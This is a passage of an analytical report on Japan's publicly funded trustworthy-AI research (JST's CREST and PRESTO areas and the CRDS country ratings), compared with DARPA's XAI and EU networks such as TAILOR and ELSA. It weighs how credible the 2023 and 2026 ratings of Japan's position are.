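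The second step was the hard one. Earlier work had applied selective inference to simpler image networks, which behave like a series of straight-line functions, so researchers could calculate the edges of *S* directly. Attention does not behave this way, so Shiraishi and colleagues searched along the line of possible scans, taking smaller steps where an attention score was close to the cut-off for highlighting. They proved that the error shrinks as the search becomes finer and wider, and that, if there is no real difference, the exact selective p-value falls below 0.05 5% of the time.

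The method was illustrated with two brain scans. In a scan with a tumour, the ordinary and selective tests both gave p-values of 0.000 to three decimal places. In a scan without a tumour, the ordinary test again gave 0.000, a false positive, while the selective test gave 0.801.

This is impressive statistics, and it addresses a real weakness of attention maps. However, a significant result means only that the highlighted area differs in brightness from the rest of the scan. The area could still be harmless, and the network's diagnosis might depend on something else. The guarantee also depends on the assumptions about noise. Whether doctors make better decisions when they see the p-value is a separate question, the kind XAI's user studies were designed to answer.

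### The argument over trusted AI

CREST's advisers worried more about the research's connection to trust than about its quality. At the first of two group discussions in 2024, some teams talked only about how an AI system should perform and did not distinguish the system from the person who relies on it. JST said the teams were talking past one another. Its reviewers had already raised similar concerns in individual reviews. In October 2023, they asked Ito's team to define what makes a consensus better and how to assess this objectively. They told Kensaku Mori's team, which builds surgical robots, to work out how its way of displaying uncertainty would lead doctors to trust the robots, and how to measure this.

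To clear up the confusion, Aizawa, the research supervisor, gave the teams a framework from Fukushima of CRDS that separates trustworthiness from trust, and many of them accepted it. Aizawa then sorted the twelve projects into four groups of three: solving social problems, cooperation between people and AI, understanding how AI works, and building infrastructure.

Aizawa also partly defended the teams that had concentrated on performance. In the 2025 self-report, Aizawa wrote that whether people trust a system and whether it is good enough to trust are very different questions, but that in social infrastructure, people's trust can largely depend on how good the system is. This seems right for something like a landslide monitor, which most people will never examine and will judge by its record. It is less convincing for a surgical robot, because the surgeon has to decide from moment to moment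 whether to follow its guidance.

The mid-term evaluators praised Aizawa's efforts, but JST records their view that, despite the discussions, a few participants still assumed that better quality would be enough to make AI trusted. The evaluators wanted the research area to tell the public how it defined trust, what its methods could guarantee, and under what conditions.

Seiji Yamada's team has the clearest answer to this criticism, because it directly studies the gap between trust and performance. Its system estimates when a person is relying on AI too much or too little and cues them to adjust. By early 2025, the team had nearly finished a prototype for doctors reading chest X-rays with AI, but could give only simple demonstrations of it.

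Aizawa and the twelve advisers, who had helped choose the teams, reviewed the individual projects in 2023 without outside evaluators, which weakens those reviews. JST does not appear to have published final evaluations of the five projects due to finish in March 2026, so the 2023 reviews remain the latest individual assessments of them.

JST has published final evaluations, from December 2023, of the first eleven researchers in the sister area under PRESTO. The assessors were again the research supervisor and the area's advisers, and they praised all eleven. Among them, Masaaki Nishino proved that adding a checker that enforces known rules to a machine-learning system need not weaken the guarantee on its accuracy. Satoshi Nishida scanned the brains of about 60 people and linked their responses to a bias against images made by AI. Ayumi Igarashi turned a theory of fair division into an app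 for sharing housework, and the app's website had more than 10,000 visits by July 2022.

### The European networks

The EU's networks mostly produced resources for other researchers. TAILOR's partners wrote a handbook of trustworthy AI and a roadmap for future research. ELSA, a Horizon Europe network for safe and secure AI that started in 2022, set up competitions, including one on answering questions about documents without leaking private information. Because all entrants in a competition work on the same data, ELSA came closer than XAI or the CREST area to the common tests that DARPA gave up. But ELSA's competitions measure properties of AI systems, such as privacy and robustness, and not whether an explanation helps a user.

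### Which outputs can be compared

The totals are hard to compare because DARPA counted participants in experiments and JST counted papers. JST's rating of "excellent" has no equivalent in XAI, whose own managers and evaluator wrote its retrospective. A handbook or a shared competition may be valuable for years without adding much to either count.

Individual results on the same problem are easier to compare. Rutgers and Yamada's team both worked on chest images, and both wanted doctors to know when to rely on an AI system. Rutgers had tested its explanations on radiologists by 2021, while Yamada's team had not yet shown that its cues improve doctors' decisions. If Yamada's team tests this, the two approaches could be compared by the accuracy of doctors' final diagnoses on the same scans.

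## How JST and outside commentators rate Japan's position

Few results from the three programmes are directly comparable, so estimates of Japan's position depend heavily on expert judgement. Much of that judgement comes from CRDS, which rates countries field by field in its research surveys. CRDS knows the subject well, but it belongs to JST and recommended some of the research that JST later funded, so it has an interest in how Japan is rated.

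### A strength Japan hoped to build

On 22 January 2020, Fukushima of CRDS spoke at a press briefing held by JST's president. The talk's subtitle repeated the 2019 proposal that Japan should make safe, high-quality AI a competitive strength.

The argument started from a change in how engineers build software. In conventional development, they divide a system into parts, specify what each should do, and test the parts before testing the whole. With machine learning, they have no complete specification to test against, and one extra training example can change the whole system's behaviour. Fukushima gave the example of a Volvo system for spotting large animals on the road that recognised deer but not kangaroos.

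Industry would therefore need a new kind of engineering, which CRDS called AI software engineering. Fukushima wanted Japan to use it to make its AI industries more competitive internationally. This account describes the problem well but gives no reason to expect Japan to solve it first. Fukushima pointed to two Japanese groups that started in April 2018: MLSE, a research group on machine-learning engineering, and QA4AI, a consortium on quality assurance. The same slide listed DARPA's XAI and Assured Autonomy programmes, a German project on self-driving cars and a Canadian research initiative. Fukushima wrote that quality could be expected to become a Japanese strength, but did not rank the countries.

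### Equal marks in 2023

In its 2023 survey, CRDS rated five countries and regions in AI software engineering. It marked basic research, meaning work at universities and national institutes, separately from applied research and development, which includes prototypes. CRDS uses four marks:

- ◎ for particularly notable activity or results;
- ○ for notable activity or results;
- △ for no notable activity or results;
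- × for nothing worth special mention.

An arrow beside each mark shows whether the level has risen, held steady or fallen over the past one or two years. The marks express CRDS's own view after studying the field and are not relative to Japan's level. CRDS gives no numerical thresholds for them.

CRDS gave Japan, the United States, Europe and China the same mark, ○ with a rising arrow, for both kinds of research, but in its comments it described differences in effort and depth. It wrote that "a small number of core researchers" led Japan's basic research and that the pool of researchers was "still thin". For the United States, it noted "comparatively large" government investment in basic research and cited XAI and Assured Autonomy.

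Some of the evidence was also old. XAI ended in 2021 and Assured Autonomy was due to end in April 2022. For basic research in Europe, CRDS cited only PEGASUS, a German project on testing self-driving cars that finished in 2019. CRDS acknowledged elsewhere in the chapter that PEGASUS tested driving systems as a whole and did not explicitly address safety requirements for the AI inside them. CRDS left Horizon out of the table, so the European mark is a poor guide to EU-funded research.

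CRDS still treated strength in quality as a goal for Japan. It recommended a central body to coordinate academic research and training, trials in real applications, and standard-setting. It also wanted the government to adopt quality and safety criteria and set up an organisation to certify AI systems against them.

### A higher mark and a lower one in 2026

By February 2026, CRDS had moved AI software engineering into a much broader field, "AI risk countermeasures". The new field also covers fake media, false statements by chatbots, criminal misuse, emotional dependence on AI, and ways to supervise systems that may become more capable than their supervisors.

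| Country or region | Basic, 2023 | Applied, 2023 | Basic, 2026 | Applied, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | ○ | ○ | ◎ | △ |
| United States | ○ | ○ | ◎ | ◎ |
| Europe | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ |
| China | ○ | ○ | ◎ | ◎ |
| South Korea | × | × | △ | ○ |

Every arrow pointed upwards in 2026. In 2023, only South Korea's had been flat.

CRDS now gives Japan the top mark for basic research, level with the United States and China and above Europe, but the lowest mark of the five countries and regions for applied research. It based the basic research mark on Japan's early work on quality guidelines, its part in international standards, and the international presence of its research on fake media. It added that Japan had relied on a few core institutions, such as the National Institute of Informatics (NII), but was starting to strengthen its organisation. For example, Japan's AI Safety Institute was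 cooperating with the safety group of LLM-jp, an NII-centred project on large language models. The group has released a dataset for making Japanese-language models safer.

On the applied side, CRDS credited Japan with practical guidelines but said its industry had been slow to adopt digital technology and generative AI. Japanese developers of large models were still trying to catch up with the United States and China.

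In rating the United States, CRDS cited the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon, technology companies' investment in university research, and the country's lead in both building large models and making them safe. The US ratings no longer depend on DARPA. CRDS credited Europe with strong basic research in AI safety, ethics and formal methods (which use mathematics to check that a system meets its specification), and with preparing for certification under the AI Act.

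### What the new definition changed

South Korea's rating shows the effect of the redefinition most clearly. In 2023, CRDS found nothing worth mentioning there in AI software engineering. Three years later, it gave the country a higher applied rating than Japan, largely because the company NAVER had started developing a large language model relatively early and was following ethical principles as it did so. Such a model would have counted for little under the old definition.

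The same change probably explains Japan's lower applied mark. CRDS reported a rising trend in Japan's applied research in both surveys, which is hard to reconcile with a fall from ○ to △ unless the field or the standard had changed. CRDS based the △ on the general weakness of Japan's AI industry, which is not evidence that the systems Japanese companies build are unreliable.

Japan's gain in basic research is also partly due to reclassification. In 2023, CRDS cited two Japanese quality guidelines, one from QA4AI and one from the national research institute AIST, as evidence of applied work. In 2026, it cited them as evidence of both basic and applied work. The old field also did not include research on fake media, one of Japan's better subjects. Japanese basic research may well have improved too, but the marks don't show by how much.

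CRDS's decision to rate Japan above Europe is particularly doubtful. Its 2026 chapter described Japanese projects at length, with their leaders and dates, but its ratings covered basic research in Europe in a single sentence and mentioned no Horizon projects. An assessor who gave full weight to networks such as TAILOR and ELSA might have rated Europe level with Japan, or ahead.

### Papers and patents

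CRDS also publishes figures on research output, most recently in *R&D Trends in Scientific Papers and Patent Statistics (2026)* (2025). It did not use paper or patent counts to justify either of Japan's marks in the risk field. Its ratings used such counts only for China, which publishes more AI papers than any other country.

CRDS's 2024 analysis of AI for perception and movement gives some idea of the competition. This neighbouring field includes most machine-learning research and has at least ten times as many papers and patents as the other fields CRDS tracks. CRDS found that China and the United States dominated both papers and patents among individual countries. China overtook the United States in share of papers in 2014 and in number of top-10% most-cited papers in 2019. CRDS's summary of the main points does not mention Japan.

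Paper counts are an unreliable measure of leadership. Europe published slightly more papers than the United States but had fewer among the most-cited 1% and 10%. Eight of the ten institutions with the most papers were Chinese and none were American, yet American companies produced most of the best-known systems. The data also stopped in 2021, before the generative AI boom, during which CRDS expected the American companies' lead to grow. For the same reasons, the CREST area's 530 international papers don't establish how influential it is.

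### The view from inside the CREST area

Aizawa, the research supervisor, was blunter than CRDS, writing in JST's 2025 self-report that Japan was not currently in a position to lead the world in AI. She wanted Japan first to train people who could compete internationally and had the basic research skills to innovate, and she warned against demanding quick results.

This admission is striking because it appears in a document meant to show that a programme was going well. But Aizawa was writing about AI as a whole, so her remark does not contradict CRDS's top mark for basic research on AI risks. It also supports the case for the long-term funding of basic research that JST provides.

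The area's advisers had raised a similar concern in November 2023. They commented that Japan had little international presence in AI and that the area should work harder at international cooperation. JST responded by urging teams to keep presenting at international conferences and taking part in joint events, and by continuing to approach the US National Science Foundation.

That approach and the joint calls with France both failed. By February 2025, JST was looking at CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that was considering cooperating with JST programmes on AI. Aizawa was willing to discuss a partnership if the two sides' interests matched.

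The American failure fits the advisers' complaint but is weak evidence for it, because two funders need compatible subjects, rules and timetables before they can support a joint project. American researchers could have thought highly of the Japanese teams and still had no money to work with them.

In its 2026 chapter, CRDS explained Japan's difficulties more broadly, saying that the country had not adapted well enough as AI research became faster and more expensive and a few companies increasingly kept the leading work to themselves. CRDS recommended shared large-scale computers and robots, common collections of models and data, more flexible funding programmes, and a hub organisation for researchers. It also called for more support for international cooperation in research and rule-making, and for programmes in which scholars from the humanities and social sciences could take a leading part.

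CRDS also worried about training. As AI takes over routine programming, human developers will mostly design and check systems. Senior engineers learned to do this through years of ordinary programming, and CRDS questioned whether younger ones could acquire the same judgement without it. This matters for a country that wants to compete on quality, because judging quality would be their job.

### Judgements from outside JST

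Outside commentators seldom compare public funding for trustworthy-AI research in Japan, the United States and Europe. Regulation is easier to compare. The EU has a binding AI Act, while Japan passed an AI law in May 2025 that contains no penalties and relies in practice on voluntary guidelines for business. These differences affect companies greatly, but they don't show which funder got better research for its money.

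A more useful test is how people outside JST judge Japanese work, and the best example is in standards. SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, is the main international body in the field. CRDS reports that Japan has a leading role in 17 of the committee's 67 projects, about a quarter. The committee's work also reflects AIST's quality guideline. This influence is impressive for one country, but it does not guarantee that Japanese companies will benefit from the standards.

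Individual CREST teams have also won recognition abroad, according to JST's 2025 self-report:

- Isao Echizen's fake-media team won a five-year impact award in biometrics two years running.
- Mahito Sugiyama's team took first and third place in ROAD-R, a challenge held for the NeurIPS conference in 2023. Its system added logical rules to a trained object-recognition model of the kind used in self-driving cars.
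- Researchers at Google DeepMind and Harvard cited the work of Takayuki Ito's team on AI and group decisions.

If Echizen's award is for papers published five years earlier, as its name suggests, those papers predate the CREST grant, which began in late 2020. The award would then be evidence of an existing Japanese strength that JST chose to support. Sugiyama's result is better evidence for the programme itself, because JST selected that team in 2022.

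JST and CRDS chose which successes to report, so these examples probably make Japan look stronger than a full survey would. CRDS also recorded some less flattering comparisons. It considered a guideline from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS comparable in detail to the two Japanese ones. It also said that Japan was late to join the international network of fact-checking organisations. The network began in 2015, and its first two Japanese members joined in May 2023.

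### Is quality a Japanese strength?

JST has an interest in rating Japan highly, both because it funds some of the research and because its CRDS was partly assessing the results of its own advice. In March 2018, CRDS called for basic research on countering fake information. In 2026, it presented Echizen's CREST project as a response to that call, and cited Japan's research on fake media as a reason for the top mark.

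The circle of researchers is also small. At the January 2020 briefing, Fukushima used work by Echizen, Ito and Kentaro Inui to illustrate what Japan could do. Later that year, JST chose five team leaders in CREST's first round, including all three of them. They were prominent researchers and may simply have been the obvious candidates. Aizawa and the leaders of three of the twelve teams are based at NII, which was also the main base for two other JST projects on AI safety and quality. CRDS criticised the dependence on a few institutions, and JST's grants have reinforced it, though they may also have deepened the field.

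The marks also suit JST, because the ◎ is for basic research, which JST mainly funds, and the △ is for applied work, which depends more on companies and NEDO. Even so, CRDS gave Japan the lowest applied mark of the five, and its criticisms of Japan deserve more confidence than its praise.

On the evidence, Japan is strong in standards and guidelines and has some excellent research groups. This falls short of the 2020 claim, which was about making Japanese industry more competitive. CRDS gave no evidence that foreign customers prefer Japanese AI because it is safer, and its applied rating suggests that the commercial advantage has not yet appeared. Japanese companies will struggle to sell reliable AI abroad if they are slow to adopt the technology themselves.

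Cars may offer the best chance, since Japan already has large manufacturers and CRDS considers the car industry the most advanced in dealing with AI safety. Denso, a Japanese parts maker, has been developing ways to assure the quality of systems that contain AI. An NII-based project under another JST programme extended Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules that define conditions, such as a safe following distance, under which a self-driving car will not cause an accident. The extended version is meant to prove that the car can also reach its goal, for instance by pulling over safely in traffic. Fukushima had this kind of engineering in mind, but a proof about driving rules does not yet amount to a commercial advantage.

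Buyers also need a way to recognise quality. The certification body that CRDS recommended in 2023 would have helped, but Japan has taken only partial steps. Its AI Safety Institute published a guide to safety evaluation in 2024 and an open-source testing tool in 2025. Large certification companies are beginning to offer audits against ISO/IEC 42001, but this international standard covers how an organisation manages its AI, so a certificate does not show that any particular product is reliable.
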